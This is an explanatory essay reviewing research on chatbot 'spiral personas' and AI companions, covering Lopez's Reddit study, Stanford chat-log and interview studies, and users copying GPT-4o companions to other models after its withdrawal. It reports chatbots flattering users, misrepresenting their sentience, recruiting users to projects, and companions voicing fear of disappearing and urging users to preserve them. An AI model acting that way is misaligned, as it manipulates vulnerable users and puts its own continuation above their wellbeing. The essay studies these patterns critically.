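Lopez found people who had done what a persona asked, but she had no way to count those who received a similar request and ignored it. If 10,000 people complied, the personas were very persuasive if they had asked only 20,000 people, but nearly everyone refused if they had asked ten million. Her estimate of 2,000 to 10,000 cases is between one in 400,000 and one in 80,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users at the time, but most of those users had probably never encountered a spiral persona.

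The search also covered only public posts, so it would have missed users who kept their personas private. This helps explain why the personas in the study seemed keen on publicity. Lopez lists heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors of who was affected. Without a comparison group, readers cannot tell whether these were more common among the affected users than among other people who post about AI consciousness on Reddit.

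She found few full transcripts, so in most cases she couldn't tell whether the user or the model first suggested a project. One transcript of about 100,000 words seemed to show the whole sequence, in which a seed produced a persona and the user was working on a project within 24 hours. But she notes that this user might have had stored memories or special instructions that didn't appear in the chat.

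Lopez did all of the classification herself and hasn't published the raw data, partly to protect the people in it. Readers asked for anonymised data and for interviews. When a commenter questioned her claim that most of the cases were harmful, she replied that she might have overstated it, and she edited the post.

About half of the accounts she was tracking stopped posting about spirals between August 2025 and March 2026. She attributes the decline largely to OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o. That may be right, but OpenAI restored the model to paying users within days, and some users may have lost interest over those seven months anyway.

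### Chat logs and interviews from Stanford

Two projects led from Stanford University have since collected some of what Lopez lacked. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analyses the conversations themselves, using 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The "spiral" in the title is a conversation in which false beliefs grow, and is unrelated to the symbol.

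The chatbots flattered or excessively agreed with users in more than 70% of their messages. Most often they did this by rephrasing and extending what the user had said, commonly adding that the user was unique or that the idea had grand implications. All 19 users came to treat the chatbot as a person, and all received messages that misrepresented its sentience or abilities. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience in its next three messages.

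This supports two parts of Lopez's account, that chatbots tell people they are conscious and that they build up people's sense of their own importance. It also gives some support to the role-play explanation, because the claims became more frequent when the user's own messages invited them. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest, but this may be because people who are enjoying a conversation are more likely both to say something affectionate and to carry on.

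The study's summary doesn't mention seeds, spores or messages carried from one chatbot to another. The study included only people who said they had been harmed, so, like Lopez's study, it can't show how often such conversations happen or how often people disengage from them.

*Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with nine people from an online community for those who had been through such spirals. One said that their project with ChatGPT "was basically about bringing forth sentience". Another believed that the Tao was speaking to them and said, "I had a job I needed to be doing". Some saw themselves as saviours, and some dismissed their families' worries.

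These accounts are much better evidence about motives than Reddit posts, because the researchers could be sure that a person was answering. They suggest that Lopez and her critic were both partly right, since a person can want to help an AI and also enjoy being chosen to do it. But all nine people had already decided that the experience was harmful, so they can't represent users who still talk to a persona and are happy with it. Interviews with current users would be particularly useful, if those users agreed to answer without their chatbot's help.

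### Rebuilding GPT-4o's personas

Many people who had grown attached to a persona had reason to copy it when they heard that its model would be withdrawn. OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and restored it after protests. CivAI quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as "roon", who said many of the pleas he received were "clearly written by 4o". These messages don't show that GPT-4o started the campaign, because people who use a chatbot for all their other writing will also use it to write complaints about losing it.

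On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. This time it didn't bring the model back, though programmers could still reach some versions directly. Wu (2026) explains in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that on 17 February OpenAI also removed the version that followed ChatGPT's updates, and that the newest fixed version left dated from November 2024. Anyone who paid to use that version would be talking to GPT-4o as it was before the updates of early 2025.

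Three days before the retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that people were trying to make their own replacements. The best account of how people do this is *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 13 people with AI companions, a survey of 43 and an analysis of 41,867 Reddit posts and comments. The researchers collected their data between October and December 2025, after the first withdrawal but before the final one.

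Their participants had moved companions from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini, Le Chat and models on their own computers. They generally did this by copying the companion's custom instructions and a set of "memory documents" recording the relationship into the new service. Some people kept the memory documents in Google Docs or a note-taking program.

Some people wrote the instructions themselves, others worked them out with the companion over many conversations, and at least one let the companion write them. Three interviewees said that their companion had produced memory documents directly, and three described it as the main organiser of the whole system. One had saved a statement in which the companion described what it was, so that she could later give it back to a model as the truth if she needed "to remind him".

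Participants reported that the companions themselves had sometimes asked for memory documents, and many said that theirs had actively encouraged the move. Some companions expressed panic or said they were afraid of disappearing, which Lee and colleagues think probably motivated people to act. Lopez found the same behaviour in spiral personas, though Lee's participants mostly wanted a partner rather than a movement. The same competing explanations apply here. A user who tells her companion that its model is about to be withdrawn sets up a scene in which fear is the obvious reply.

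These users understood what they were copying far better than the people passing along base64, but refusing was emotionally harder. The photograph owner could stop and still have her photographs, while a person who ignored an AI companion that seemed frightened might feel that she was letting someone die.

The reported results were mixed. One participant said that her companion on Grok "still says all the same things", if a little less poetically. Another, who moved to Gemini, accepted that his would be "a little bit different". PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a new home* describes a user who moved a companion called Rowan to Claude and then directed readers to a guide to doing the same on Patreon, a site where supporters pay creators. Someone selling a guide has a reason to say that the move worked, and people with nothing to sell may also think they recognize their companion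 because they badly want to.

Many people seem not to have seen a copy as a solution. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from between August 2025 and March 2026, and had a model classify them. Of those with enough text to classify, only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives or moving elsewhere. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. The hashtag attracted people who wanted the model back, so those who had moved successfully would have had less reason to use it.

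*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) also found few accounts of users moving their companions to another platform, and suggests that these users saw the companion as part of OpenAI's system. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes other users who separate the two and talk about carrying a companion's "essence" between platforms. Users' beliefs about what the companion is may determine whether they try to copy it.

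A pasted description can give a new model the companion's name, shared history and some favourite phrases, but not GPT-4o's weights. To find out how much of the companion survives, researchers could show users unlabelled replies from three sources: GPT-4o with the saved texts, the new model with the same texts, and the new model with a description of somebody else's companion. If users couldn't tell the first two apart but easily recognised the third, the saved texts would account for most of what they recognise as their companion. OpenAI has withdrawn the version of GPT-4o those users knew, so it is hard for anyone outside the company to compare the first two.
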